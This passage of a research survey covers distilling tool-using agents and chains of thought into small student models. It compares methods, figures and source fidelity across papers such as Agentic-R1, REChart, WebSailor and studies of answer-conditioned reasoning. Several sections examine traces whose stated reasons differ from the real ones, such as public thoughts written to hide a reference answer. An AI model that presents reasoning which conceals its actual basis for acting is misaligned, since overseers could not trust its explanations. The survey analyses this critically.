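The chain-of-thought students are also a weak baseline. Chain-of-thought distillation lowered the 3B model's average from 29.2 to 27.7 and barely changed the 7B model's, perhaps because Qwen2.5 had already had so much training of this kind. A 7B model prompted to act as an agent, without distillation, scored 36.5, higher than the distilled chain-of-thought model of the same size. Much of the advantage at 7B therefore comes from having tools. Agent distillation matters more for the smaller models, which could hardly use the tools beforehand. It raised the 1.5B model's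 score from 7.9 to 28.0 and the 3B model's from 21.2 to 33.6.

The students with retrieved documents received Wikipedia passages with each question, in training and in use, but could not search again. Comparing them with the agents helps separate access to facts from the skill of searching for them. On HotpotQA, the passages raised the 3B chain-of-thought student's score from 26.8 to 40.6, while the plain agent scored 48.4. Across the four sizes, the passages alone account for between 58% and 75% of the agent's advantage on this test. On MuSiQue, whose questions require three linked facts, the passages slightly lowered the 3B student's score, from 6.4 to 4.6, while the agent scored 13.0. A question about the founder of the city where someone was born is hard to answer from one search, because the second query depends on the result of the first. On mathematics problems, the passages were mostly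 a distraction.

Sampling eight times per step also gives the agents more computation than the chain-of-thought students had. To control for this, Kang and colleagues gave the 3B chain-of-thought student the same amount of computation and took a majority vote over its repeated answers. Voting widened the student's lead over the agent on MATH but helped little on factual questions, and the agent stayed ahead on AIME.

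The larger agents do worst on MATH. The 7B agent scored 67.8 with both additions, against 72.6 for the chain-of-thought student. Some of these problems require an exact expression that a program doesn't readily produce. Asked for the arcsine of −1/2, a 3B agent wrote correct code and got −0.5236. It then wrote that the exact value was 5π/6 (about 2.62) and that this lay between −π/2 and π/2. The correct answer was −π/6. The action and observation were correct, but the thought that interpreted them was wrong.

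The first-thought prefix raised every student's average by 0.7 to 2.4 points, but it also made the students search less often. In one example, a question depended on who founded geometry. The student with the prefix stated that it was Euclid, while the student without it looked the founder up. This happens because the teacher wrote these prefixes without using tools, so some of them state facts from memory, and a small student copies the habit without having the teacher's knowledge.

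Kang and colleagues used one family of models and one teacher. They say their method does not directly improve a student's core reasoning, and their results are consistent with that. The students got better at finding facts and delegating arithmetic, but improved less consistently on problems where neither helps.

### Separating thoughts from actions

Kang and colleagues' loss treats every token the agent writes alike, although a trajectory usually has many more tokens of thought than of action. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Agent Distillation for Large Language Model Agents*, give each its own term:

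L = λᵣ · L(thoughts) + λₐ · L(actions).

Each term measures the gap between the teacher's and student's next-token probabilities, and the observations stay masked. On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, a 340-million-parameter student succeeded 56.3% of the time, against 52.1% with ordinary token-level distillation. A 7B LLaMA student scored 68.0%, against 64.2%. The gains were around four points in most settings, though the models, such as GPT-2 and the first LLaMA, are old.

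It isn't obvious why this should help, because Liu and colleagues set both weights to 1, and two sums with equal weights normally add up to the single sum they replace. They say each term uses a separate vocabulary, so words for thinking and words for acting don't compete for probability. This assumes the vocabularies don't overlap, but in their own example the word "tray" appears in both the thought and the action.

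Their ablations are also hard to reconcile. A student trained with the action term alone succeeded 49.5% of the time in one table and 52.7% in another, for what looks like the same experiment. That gap is nearly as large as the improvement they report. In both tables, though, learning thoughts and actions together works better than learning either alone.

They also report that the student's reasoning matches the teacher's more often (71.5% compared with 68.1%). This measures resemblance to the teacher, not faithfulness.

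### Two teachers in one trace

An agent with a code interpreter is good at long calculations, while a model that reasons at length in words often does better on abstract problems. In *Agentic-R1*, Du, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to teach one student model both approaches. Its teachers were OpenHands, a tool-using agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and DeepSeek-R1, which worked only in text.

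For each problem, a randomly chosen teacher writes the first solution. The second teacher sees that solution and then writes its own. If the second solution is right, the training text contains both solutions with a transition sentence between them, even if the first is wrong. If only the first is right, the text contains that solution alone, and if both are wrong, the problem is dropped from the data. After balancing, 2,600 trajectories remained.

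Du and colleagues wrote the transition sentences in advance. One of them is "Wait, using text reasoning is too tedious, let us try code reasoning." But tedium didn't cause the switch in the teachers' run, because the second teacher was going to take over regardless of what the first one wrote. Each half of the text may accurately record what one teacher did, but the sentence explaining the switch has no source fidelity. The student learns to give such reasons for its own switches, which may or may not be the real ones.

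The student was a 7B model already distilled from DeepSeek-R1. With a large token budget, it averaged 63.1 on five mathematics tests before this training and 62.8 after it. It improved on two sets of problems with very large answers, from 56.3 to 59.3 and from 44.5 to 49.4, but fell from 89.2 to 82.4 on MATH500. Du and colleagues then had the student try each problem 16 times and trained it on some of those attempts, each followed by a teacher's confirmation or correction in text. This second round raised the average to 67.4.

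Joining the solutions mattered, however. A student trained on whole trajectories from one teacher or the other scored 50.8 on a set of AMC competition problems, compared with 82.2 for the student trained on joined solutions. The model had scored 84.8 before training, so joining the solutions mostly kept training from lowering its score. The student also learned to be somewhat selective in using its tools. It ran code on 79.2% of the combinatorics problems, which involve large numbers, and on 52.0% of the AMC problems.

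### Chemistry agents

Chemistry suits this kind of distillation because software can calculate many molecular properties exactly, while language models often misread the text strings that represent molecules. In *Verifiable Chemical Reasoning through Tool-Calling Agentic Workflow*, Gaudeau, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) say that smaller models distilled from their workflow still perform well, but their abstract gives no scores or baseline.

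Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic reinforcement learning empowers next-generation chemical language models for molecular design*, give figures for a similar system, ChemCRAFT. They start with chains of thought about molecules, insert tool calls, run the calls in chemistry software, and have the teacher rewrite its reasoning around the results. Some thoughts in the training data were therefore written after the results they seem to anticipate. They then train students of 7 and 14 billion parameters with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

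When counting functional groups (small clusters of atoms that determine how a molecule reacts), ChemCRAFT was off by 0.03 on average, compared with 0.11 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.36 for Qwen2.5-32B. When modifying molecules, it improved their solubility by 1.58 on average, compared with 1.38 for Gemini and 0.42 for Qwen2.5-7B. It succeeded at adding a group to a molecule 85% of the time, while Gemini always succeeded.

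One of ChemCRAFT's tools identifies functional groups directly, so the near-perfect counting shows mainly that the student calls the tool and reports its output. This ability is useful to a chemist who wants to run a small model locally. But the scores combine the effects of tools, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and don't separate out distillation's contribution.

### Starting from the student's own mistakes

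Most of these student models learn from a teacher's full demonstrations, which rarely show how to recover from the student's own mistakes. On-policy distillation would help, but it requires the teacher's probabilities.

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) describes a remedy that needs fewer teacher steps. The student first learns from some full demonstrations and then attempts the training tasks. At a random step in each attempt, the teacher takes over for a few steps. In the share example, the student might search for the 2015 price, get $20, and then search for the wrong company's 2020 price. The teacher would read all of this and write the next thought and search.

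The loss covers only the teacher's steps. The student's earlier steps stay in the text alongside the observations, so the student reads its own mistake without being trained to repeat it. The hybrid trajectory also has good source fidelity, since a student actually made that mistake and a teacher responded to it.

The researchers compared this with collecting more full demonstrations on three tasks, each with a different teacher and student. The table gives the gain in percentage points for the shortest continuation that met their criteria.

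| Task | Student and teacher | Teacher steps | Gain over the first student | Gain over the best student with full demonstrations | Saving in teacher cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-235B | 2 | 1.55 | 0.50 | 20.4% |
| Command-line tasks | Qwen3-8B, GLM-4.6 | 3 | 7.65 | 5.43 | 82.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen3-8B | Until the end | 3.96 | 1.12 | 4.9% |

The cost savings are more impressive than the gains in accuracy. On HotpotQA the advantage over full demonstrations is half a point, and on ALFWorld it could be due to chance. The command-line gain is larger but uncertain because the test has only 70 tasks (95% interval 0.43 to 10.41).

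Letting the teacher finish the task added little on HotpotQA and the command-line tasks. When the researchers kept only the failed HotpotQA attempts that the teacher had rescued, cutting everything after the teacher's third step removed 1.6% of the training tokens and raised accuracy by 0.34 points. They suspect that the teacher's longest continuations come from tasks where it is struggling too.

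Three-step continuations also beat on-policy distillation in a separate comparison on ALFWorld. The student succeeded in 77.2% of unfamiliar households after 0.67 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation reached at most 72.9% in 9.9 hours. This is a single comparison with a very small student, but it suggests that the teacher's token probabilities are less essential than they might seem.

### Training with thoughts and running without them

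*TURA* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that the Chinese company Baidu has used since May 2025 to serve tens of millions of people. The system includes a small agent that calls services such as weather forecasts and ticket booking. The agent was fine-tuned on DeepSeek-V3's trajectories, after one judge model had removed those with invalid calls or unsound thoughts and another had dealt with wasted steps. The loss covered both thoughts and actions. In use, however, the agent is prompted to skip the thought and write the action immediately, because thoughts are slow to write and a search engine has to answer quickly.

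| Model | Correct tool calls | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (the teacher) | 82.4% | 8.7 s |
| Qwen3-1.7B, before distillation | 43.5% | 1.5 s |
| Qwen3-1.7B, distilled | 77.6% | 0.62 s |
| Qwen3-4B, before distillation | 70.1% | 2.2 s |
| Qwen3-4B, distilled | 88.3% | 0.75 s |

(The times are 80th percentiles, so four steps in five were at least this fast.)

Zhao and colleagues infer that the student has absorbed the teacher's reasoning and no longer needs to write it out. The results do show that a small model can choose the right tool call without writing out any reasoning, at least when the task is simple. Half of the queries in their benchmark need no more than one tool call, and 95% have a single purpose.

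Zhao and colleagues report no test of whether the thoughts helped during training, which would require training another student on the same filtered actions without the thoughts. They also don't report whether the distilled student becomes even more accurate when it writes out its thoughts in use. The filtering alone could explain why the 4B student outperformed its teacher, since the student wasn't trained on the calls that the judges rejected.

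Leaving out the thoughts also does not remove all the written working. In the share example, an agent without thoughts would still write two searches and then the code 300 ÷ 20 × 130. It would have both prices in its context when it wrote the code, and the code shows the calculation. The missing text is mostly the plan, which matters more in a task with many steps than in a single call to a weather service.

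The agent can often make the right tool call without writing a thought first. If Baidu let it write one before each call, the thought might look like the reason for the call, but its presence would be poor evidence that the agent relied on it.

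## Rewriting a pipeline's record as a single chain of thought

Most people who distil a pipeline edit its raw record before training the student on it. They merge the speakers into one, remove hints, add missing thoughts or cut the length, usually with another language model, to produce a text that one model could plausibly have written alone. Almost every such edit reduces source fidelity, because the text no longer records exactly what the pipeline did.

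Suppose two agents, a solver and a critic, work on the share question. The solver searches for both prices and gets $20 and $130. Without running any code, it writes that $300 buys 12 shares, worth $1,560. The critic objects that 300 ÷ 20 is not 12. The solver runs the calculation as code and answers $1,950. Three common edits might change this record as follows.

| Edit | Resulting text | What the rewriter saw | What the text hides or gets wrong |
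|---|---|---|---|
| Merge the speakers | "That buys 12 shares. Wait, I should check the division. It's 15, so they were worth $1,950." | The whole record | The critic caught the mistake, not the solver |
| Write a new thought for the first search | "The 2015 price was probably about $20, so I'll look it up." | The search and its result | The solver didn't know the price before it searched |
| Shorten | "At $20 each, $300 buys 15 shares. At $130 each, they were worth $1,950." | The whole record | There were two searches, a mistake and a critic |

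The second text is a bad case that a careful prompt would try to prevent. The third contains no false statements, but a reader couldn't tell from it how the agents reached the answer.

### Several speakers in one voice

In *REChart*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2026) merged the work of five agents into one trace. Their student model takes a picture of a chart and an instruction, such as a request to move the legend, and writes Python code that draws the edited chart.

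To produce the training data, a planner writes an overall plan, a reasoner adds one passage of reasoning at a time, and a generator turns the reasoning so far into code. A separate program draws the chart and scores it from 0 to 100. If the score reaches 85, a finalizer writes a closing thought. Otherwise a critic writes an objection and the reasoner tries again, up to nine times in all.

The critic has to phrase its objection in the first person, as in "Wait, I should re-examine the legend layout", so the objection reads as the reasoner's own second thoughts in the finished trace. The trace leaves out the low score that prompted the objection and the code that received that score. The student therefore learns to write "Wait" where a scorer found fault with a chart, without having access to the scorer or the chart. The first person still makes sense, because the student will work without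 a critic and will have to raise any objections itself.

Two further edits are harder to notice. The planner sees the correct code but the reasoner doesn't, so the plan at the top of the trace may contain details that nobody could have worked out from the picture. When three passages in a row fail to beat the best score so far, the system deletes all three and goes back to the earlier state, so the trace shows steadier progress than the agents made.

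The planner's look at the correct code may not even have been necessary. Without the planner, the pipeline still solved 42.6% of problems within nine rounds, the same as with it, though it used 16% more tokens. Without the critic the figure fell to 24.8%. (Liu and colleagues write that the planner matters most for the success rate, but their own figures point to the critic.)

Fine-tuning on about 200,000 of these traces raised an 8B student's score on ChartEdit, a test of chart editing, from 67.3 to 73.4. It also cut the student's average reasoning length across three tests from about 8,300 tokens to 2,400. These are useful gains, but it's hard to say how much of them came from the merging without a student trained on the unmerged record for comparison.

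### Removing the hint

In REChart, the hint influences the trace only through the plan. In *Agentic-Ideation*, Zhao, Kong and colleagues (2026) used a hint to guide every step and then removed all mention of it.

Their student reads ten of the references from a scientific paper and proposes a research idea. An unguided agent rarely arrives at the idea the paper actually had, so it takes many attempts to collect trajectories that do. Zhao and colleagues therefore give the paper's idea to the agent that controls the search. At each step,

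(private thought, public thought, action) = controller(history, plan, reference idea).

The private thought is used to compare progress so far with the reference idea and pick the tool call that will close the gap. The public thought justifies the same call using only the history, as though the reference idea did not exist. The training text includes the public thoughts, the tool calls and their results, but not the private thoughts.

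This is an unusually clear loss of source fidelity, because the pipeline records the real reason for each action and then discards it. The public thought may be sensible, but it explains a choice that the controller made for other reasons. The controller also writes both thoughts together, with the reference idea in its context, so only its instructions keep that idea out of the public thought.

The method needs one attempt per usable trajectory, while unguided agents need an average of 12. This comparison somewhat favors the method, because a trajectory counts as usable if it ends at the reference idea, which the guided controller already had. The method still saves money by requiring fewer attempts.

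Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 4,646 of these trajectories raised the overall score of its ideas from 5.90 to 6.67 out of 10, as judged by four language models. Human experts, who didn't know which model produced each idea, gave the trained model's ideas 6.45 and the original model's 5.55. However, the original model had no search tools, so the gain reflects both tools and training. A comparison with a student trained on the successful unguided trajectories would be more informative, because it could show whether the invented reasons do any harm.

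### Thoughts written after the actions

Some records contain actions but no thoughts, and others contain thoughts that the dataset's builders don't want. In both cases, the builders can have a model write new thoughts to fit the actions. How much information they give the model varies.

| System | Who chose the actions | What the writer of the thoughts saw |
|---|---|---|
| PC Agent-E | People using their own computers | The history, the action, and the screen just before it |
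| Embodied-Reasoner | GPT-4o, using a simulator's data on where everything was | The history, the latest view of the room, and the next action |
| WebSailor | A reasoning model with web tools | The history, the action, and what the action returned |

*Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (He, Jin and Liu, 2025) describes PC Agent-E, whose developers recorded the screenshots, clicks and keystrokes of two people doing 312 tasks on Windows computers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote a thought for each action. Claude was instructed in its prompt to write in the first person, as if in real time and without hindsight. A red mark on the screenshot showed where the person had clicked, and Claude was instructed not to mention the mark.

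The actions in this dataset have high source fidelity. The thoughts may be good guesses, but no one can check them because the recordings don't show what the two people were thinking.

Training a 72B model on the human trajectories with these reconstructed thoughts raised its success rate on 141 Windows tasks only from 14.9% to 17.2%, or about three tasks. He et al. then had Claude suggest nine alternative next steps at every point in the recordings, each with a thought, and training on the larger set raised the rate to 36.0%. Claude wrote each of these extra thoughts before choosing the action, but the larger set also had ten times as many actions, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the order.

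*Embodied-Reasoner* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) constructs its example searches from simulator data rather than recording an agent's search. The student model controls a simulated household robot that has to find objects in unfamiliar rooms. If the data place a keychain in a drawer, GPT-4o lists the fewest actions needed to get it: go to the drawer, open it, pick up the keychain. The system then adds stops at the side table, the desk and the sofa to make this look like a search. Finally, GPT-4o writes the thoughts that lead up to each action, using five patterns that include planning, spatial reasoning and self-reflection. A thought that proposes the sofa as a likely place therefore explains a stop that the system had already added.

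Most of the first 1,128 trajectories went straight to the object or included little searching, because the route came from data the student would never have. A student trained on them might therefore open a refrigerator, find no egg, and reply that the egg didn't exist. Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by letting the student attempt new tasks and training it on 6,246 successful attempts, most of which included several searches. These attempts make up two thirds of the final dataset. They also have much better source fidelity, because the student wrote each thought before it acted and didn't know where the object was.

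WebSailor, by contrast, starts from a trajectory that already has thoughts. Li, Zhang and Yin (2025), in *WebSailor*, used open reasoning models such as QwQ-32B to answer hard questions by searching the web. They kept the successful actions and observations but discarded the thoughts, for two reasons. The thoughts had a strong, wordy style that they feared the student would copy, and over dozens of tool calls they could overflow the student's context window (the amount of text it can read at once). Another model then wrote a short justification for each action:

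new thoughtₜ ~ writer( · | historyₜ₋₁, actionₜ, observationₜ ),

where the history includes the new thoughts for earlier steps. The last term is the surprising one. The writer knows what the search returned when it explains why the search was worth making. In the share example it would see the $20 before writing the reason for looking up the price, so hindsight can leak in even if the writer never states the number. It might, for instance, make a lucky search sound like an obvious choice.

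Li and colleagues fine-tuned on just over 2,000 of these trajectories and then used reinforcement learning. Their 7B model answered 6.7% of the questions in BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, while an earlier 32B agent called WebDancer answered 2.5%. They show that fine-tuning before reinforcement learning helps, but they don't compare the new thoughts with the originals. Because the originals exist, checking how often the two give the same reason for an action would take little work, and it would be one of the few direct measurements of source fidelity.

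### Cleaning and shortening

A milder edit is to clean up the record. The MiroMind Team (2026), in *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1*, found that even strong models' trajectories often contained repeated passages, calls to tools that didn't exist, and arguments that software couldn't parse. The team filtered and cleaned the data with rules before fine-tuning its research agents. Deleting a duplicated paragraph hardly affects source fidelity, but deleting a failed tool call may remove the reason for the teacher's next step, and the student loses an example of how to recover.

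In an earlier stage of training, the team also takes single turns from successful trajectories and rewrites each one to improve it, given everything before it. The student trains only on the rewritten turn. This seems a sensible way to limit the damage from rewriting, because the earlier turns stay close to the original record and there are no later turns for the new one to contradict.

Shortening usually removes far more. The best evidence on its effects comes from naive distillation with the teacher's own chain of thought. *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) collected about 283,000 correct traces from each of two teachers, then gave another model the question, trace and answer and asked it for a shorter version with the essential steps. Llama-3.3-70B cut the traces of the first teacher, Qwen3.5-397B, to 14.2% of their length on average, and Ministral-3-14B cut them to 8.6%.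 The second teacher, gpt-oss-120B, wrote traces about half as long to begin with, and the same models cut them to 21.0% and 14.7%.

The table gives the students' overall accuracy with the Qwen teacher. These students were trained with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small number of added parameters.

| Student | Full traces | Shortened by Llama | Shortened by Ministral | Answers only |
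|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 52.8 | 50.6 | 50.0 | 39.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.2 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 78.1 |

Full traces gave the best overall accuracy for every student, with both teachers, and with or without LoRA. Shortened traces lowered accuracy, but they made training 2 to 7.6 times faster and the students' own reasoning roughly 3 to 19 times shorter, which is a good trade for someone serving a small model to many users.

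The content kept in a shortened trace also matters. To compare traces of equal length, Griot and colleagues cut each Qwen trace to the length of Ministral's rewritten version. Students trained on the truncated traces usually did no better than those trained on the rewritten ones, and the smaller students often did clearly worse.

Mathematics was an exception for one student, Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 45.8 after training on full traces with LoRA and 58.1 after training on Llama's short ones. After training on the full traces, it wrote so much that it often reached the 8,192-token limit before answering. On medical questions, short traces lowered accuracy instead, and the larger students lost the most there. Griot and colleagues suggest that medical traces are dense with facts such as drug names and doses, so less can be cut safely.

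A shortened trace can include only accurate steps and still mislead by omission. If the teacher tried two methods that failed before finding one that worked, the short version may contain only the third. Griot and colleagues also leave it to future work to verify that the shortened steps still support the answer. People would probably be tempted to cut even more from a pipeline's record, which has several speakers and many observations.

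### Reasoning that the teacher never showed

The providers of many commercial models hide their reasoning and return only an answer, sometimes with a summary. Distillers can still train on a trace if they have another model write one that leads to the answer. Here there is no record to edit, so a rewriter has to start from the question and the answer. (Showing a writer the final answer can do harm of its own.)

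In *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a 4B model learns to do this from four families of open models whose traces are visible. For each question and final response, the training data pair the real trace, z⁺, with a trace that another model invented for the same response, z⁻. The loss for one pair is

L = −log σ( β [ log( R(z⁺)/R₀(z⁺) ) − log( R(z⁻)/R₀(z⁻) ) ] ).

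R(z) is the probability the model now gives a trace, given the question and the response, and R₀(z) is the probability before this training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. If training makes the real trace about 150 times as likely and the invented one about 150 times less likely, the bracket comes to 10 and the loss falls to 0.31. The model learns which kind of reasoning tends to go with which kind of response.

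To test the result, Shen and colleagues used a real trace from one model family, such as Kimi, as the reference. Their model wrote one reconstruction from Kimi's response and another from a different family's response to the same problem. Both responses had the same final answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash then chose the reconstruction closer to the real trace in strategy, order of steps, phrasing and other features. A tie counted as half a win, so the score would be about 50% if responses contained no information about their traces.

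The matching reconstruction scored between 57% and 65% for the four training families, and 61% for MiMo, a family the model had not trained on. So a final response carries some information about the reasoning behind it. But the judge only had to say which of two reconstructions was closer, and both could have been far from the original. Shared notation or phrasing might be enough to decide the comparison. Shen and colleagues also say that the test does not demonstrate recovery of the model's underlying reasoning.

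The reconstructions were still useful training data. A 1.5B student model trained on responses from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna with reconstructed reasoning added scored 8.9 points higher on GSM8K and 6.4 points higher on MATH-500 than one trained on the responses alone.

*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) trains a generator to write reasoning in the style of the Qwen family, to which the student belongs, instead of trying to match the teacher. The generator learns this style from 10,000 conversations with Qwen3.8-Max. A critic model learns to distinguish the generator's traces from real ones, and the two then train against each other for five rounds. When Anthropic's Fable 5 supplies an answer, the generator writes how a Qwen model might have reached it.

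Wang measured similarity by asking GPT-6.1 Sol how likely each trace was to have come from the Qwen family. Real Qwen traces averaged 0.66. The generator's traces scored 0.54 before the contest with the critic and 0.68 after it. When the critic picked the best of four, they scored 0.82. These traces scored well above the real ones, which suggests that the judge was rewarding a stereotype of Qwen's style. The score measures resemblance to Qwen, so it provides no evidence of how Fable 5 reached its answers.

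Wang then trained two 9B students on the same 5,000 turns and answers from Fable 5's work as a coding agent. One was trained on the reasoning that came with the data, and the other on the generator's reasoning.

| Coding test | Fable 5's reasoning | Qwen-style reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 64.6 | 68.3 |
| MBPP+ | 52.4 | 59.5 |

Wang suspects that students learn more easily from a familiar style. This is plausible, but the evidence is one training run per student, and the first student's HumanEval+ score swung from 66.5 to 33.5 and back to 64.6 during training. The lead on MBPP+ is more convincing because it held at every checkpoint. The baseline is also in some doubt. Wang notes that the strongest models return at most a short summary of their reasoning, so the "reasoning" in a public dataset of Fable 5's work may be partly summary.

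### When a rewritten trace is worth having

There are strong practical reasons to rewrite the record. A student that works alone can't consult a critic or receive a score, so a record full of critiques and scores is a poor example of what it should write. Long records may not fit in its context window. People find it easier to spot a wrong step in two paragraphs of plain reasoning than in a log of five agents and thirty tool calls.

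The evidence that rewriting makes students more accurate is weaker. In the most careful comparison, by Griot and colleagues, students trained on the original traces were more accurate. Wang's result favors rewriting, but it comes from a single run that changed the style of the traces and kept the answers fixed. The gains reported for merging voices, hiding hints and adding thoughts afterwards mostly come from testing whole training methods, without training a student on the unedited traces for comparison.

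Once a pipeline's record has been rewritten as a single chain of thought, people can no longer learn about the pipeline from the training data. If a student model keeps making the same odd search, someone who looks for the reason in its training traces may find a fluent explanation that the rewriter made up. An invented reason doesn't necessarily make the student unfaithful, since the student may come to act on the kind of reasoning it has learned to write.

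Dataset builders could avoid most of this loss by keeping the raw log beside each rewritten trace and marking which sentences the rewriter added. This would require little more than extra storage. The student would still train on the same text, and anyone investigating its behaviour could see that the critic, not the solver, had caught the mistake about the 12 shares.

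## Reasoning written with the answer already known

A pipeline that keeps only correct attempts may have nothing to keep on hard problems. *HEAL* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3-32B failed on about 13% of hard problems from AIME 2025 even with 64 attempts at each. A student might learn the most from these problems, so many pipelines show the writer the correct answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it.

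Reasoning is answer-conditioned if its writer had already seen the answer, and answer-blind if not. A filter that checks only the final answer can't distinguish the two.

### From STaR to finished workflows

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) made this technique well known with *STaR*. They had GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, answer questions with a short rationale for each, fine-tuned it on the rationales that led to correct answers, and repeated the process. This loop eventually stalls because the model learns nothing from questions it gets wrong. For those questions, they put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint and asked for a new rationale. They removed the hint before training, so the training example looks as if the model had found the answer unaided.

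The hints raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, from 68.8% to 72.5%. On GSM8K they raised it only from 10.1% to 10.7%, but the hinted rationales covered just 0.5% of the training questions there. Sampling with more randomness could not replace the hints, because it produced more right answers with wrong reasoning.

In some newer datasets, every example starts from a known answer. ComfyUI is a program for generating images and video by connecting components, called nodes, into a workflow. For *ComfyUI-R1*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 3,917 finished workflows with an average of 21 nodes. Language models read each workflow's code and a description of what it does, then wrote a user request and a rationale for the design. As with thoughts written for known actions, the rationale explains a choice that someone else had already made.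 The student also learns to list its nodes before explaining the design.

Fine-tuning on this data produced a 7B model whose workflows were valid 95% of the time, and reinforcement learning raised this to 97%. The original model reached 41% when prompted to reason. But Xu and colleagues didn't train a student on rationales written without seeing the answer, or on workflows alone, so the gain may come mostly from training on thousands of valid workflows.

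### The same problems with and without the answer

In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (July 2026) ran the missing comparison for mathematics. They had Qwen3-8B write chains of thought for the same problems under two prompts, one with only the problem and one that also gave the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. They kept the 935 problems for which both prompts had produced a correct chain, then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on each prompt's chains with the same recipe.

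The table gives accuracy, averaged over three training runs.

| Test | Answer-blind | Answer-conditioned |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.4 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.1 | 78.9 |
| MATH-500, easiest level only | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| MATH-500, hardest level only | 89.8 | 70.9 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (harder competitions) | 71.7 | 44.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple-choice science) | 37.6 | 40.2 |
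| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 54.8 | 54.0 |

The untrained model scored 95.2 on MATH-500, so training it on chains it wrote without seeing the answer barely changed its score. Training it on equally correct chains written with the answer given lowered the score by 16 points. On AIME the difference was about 27 points.

The answer-conditioned chains were about 5,800 characters shorter on average, which could have explained the damage. To test this, Lee and colleagues cut each answer-blind chain to the length of its partner, kept the correct answer at the end, and trained another student. That student scored 95.0, so the shorter length didn't cause the damage.

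They found no penalty on the multiple-choice tests and suggest this is because the model only has to select an option instead of deriving an answer. That may be right, but the untrained model scored only 41.9 on GPQA-Diamond and 54.9 on MMLU, which is surprisingly low for Qwen3-8B. If the test setup didn't get the model to reason much, it could hide a difference between the students.

The penalty extends beyond one model and one subject. Training on chains from two unrelated teachers, GLM-Z1-9B and a Nemotron model from Nvidia, lowered a Qwen3-8B student's MATH-500 score by 10.2 and 14.8 points, respectively. In programming, where the known answer was a reference solution and every kept chain passed its tests, the student lost 9.5 points on MBPP+.

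Training on answer-conditioned chains can still improve a weaker model. It raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's MATH-500 score from 79.6 to 82.4, but training on answer-blind chains raised it to 89.7. A developer who compared the model trained on answer-conditioned chains only with the original model would see a gain and have no reason to suspect a problem.

### How early the answer appears

Lee and colleagues looked for the difference between the two sets of chains in where each chain first states the correct answer. Let pos(c) be the position of that first mention in chain c, as a fraction of the chain's length. The answer-first rate of a set C of chains is the share that state the answer in the first fifth:

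AFR(C) = (1/|C|) Σ 1[pos(c) < 0.2],

where |C| is the number of chains, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.

Take five invented chains for the share question, whose answer is $1,950.

| Chain | Length in words | Word at which $1,950 first appears | Position | Answer-first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 20 | 0.05 | Yes |
| B | 500 | 90 | 0.18 | Yes |
| C | 200 | 50 | 0.25 | No |
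| D | 600 | 540 | 0.90 | No |
| E | 300 | 285 | 0.95 | No |

Two of the five chains qualify, so the answer-first rate is 40%. Chain C reaches the answer in fewer words than chain B but doesn't count, because it is a shorter chain and those words make up a larger share of it.

In the real data, the rate of early answers was 47.4% for answer-conditioned chains and 26.6% for answer-blind ones. Answer-blind chains can also give the answer early because a model sometimes solves an easy problem quickly and spends the rest of the chain checking. An early answer therefore suggests, but does not prove, that the model worked backwards.

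The increase in this rate also helps predict, before training, how much accuracy will be lost. Across eight models, its correlation with the later loss was 0.96. For the Nemotron model, a fit to earlier results predicted a loss of 17.4 points, and the actual loss was 17.6. The sample is small, and Lee and colleagues excluded a ninth model because both of its students collapsed. But the check needs only a few hundred generations and no fine-tuning.

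### What the student learns from it

A model that writes a reasoning chain c from the question q alone samples from P(c | q). If it is also given the answer a, it samples from P(c | q, a) instead. Fine-tuning on these answer-conditioned chains pushes the student towards reasoning that is likely only when the answer is known, even though the student will only ever have the question.

Suppose a model opens with "It should come to $1,950" 2% of the time when working alone, and 40% of the time when the answer is in its prompt. A student trained on the responses written with the answer in the prompt learns to open with a figure about 40% of the time. On a new question it has no figure to copy, so it has to guess one. Zelikman and colleagues noticed in 2022 that giving the model the answer changes the distribution of its rationales, but thought the changed distribution might be a better one to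 search for rationales.

To see which chains did the damage, Lee and colleagues divided the answer-conditioned set into 438 chains that state the answer in the first fifth and 497 that don't, and trained a student on each. They also trained two students on the answer-blind chains for the same problems, in case one group of problems was simply easier. These are the MATH-500 scores from one run:

| Problems | Answer-blind chains | Answer-conditioned chains |
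|---|---|---|
| The 438 with an early answer | 94.0 | 64.2 |
| The other 497 | 94.8 | 86.2 |

The two answer-conditioned students differ by 22.0 points and the two answer-blind ones by 0.8, so chains that state the answer early do about 21 points of extra harm. Averaged over three runs, the extra harm was 16.9 points. Chains that state it later still lower the score by 8.6 points, so filtering out early answers only partly fixes the problem.

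They then took the 438 early chains and deleted the line in each that first stated the answer, typically about 1.4% of the text. The student's score rose from 64.2 to 88.8. This doesn't fit easily with the view that the whole chain is a harmful justification, since most of the remaining text turned out to be reasonable training data even though its writer could see the answer. Much of the damage seems to come from teaching the student to state an answer before working one out.

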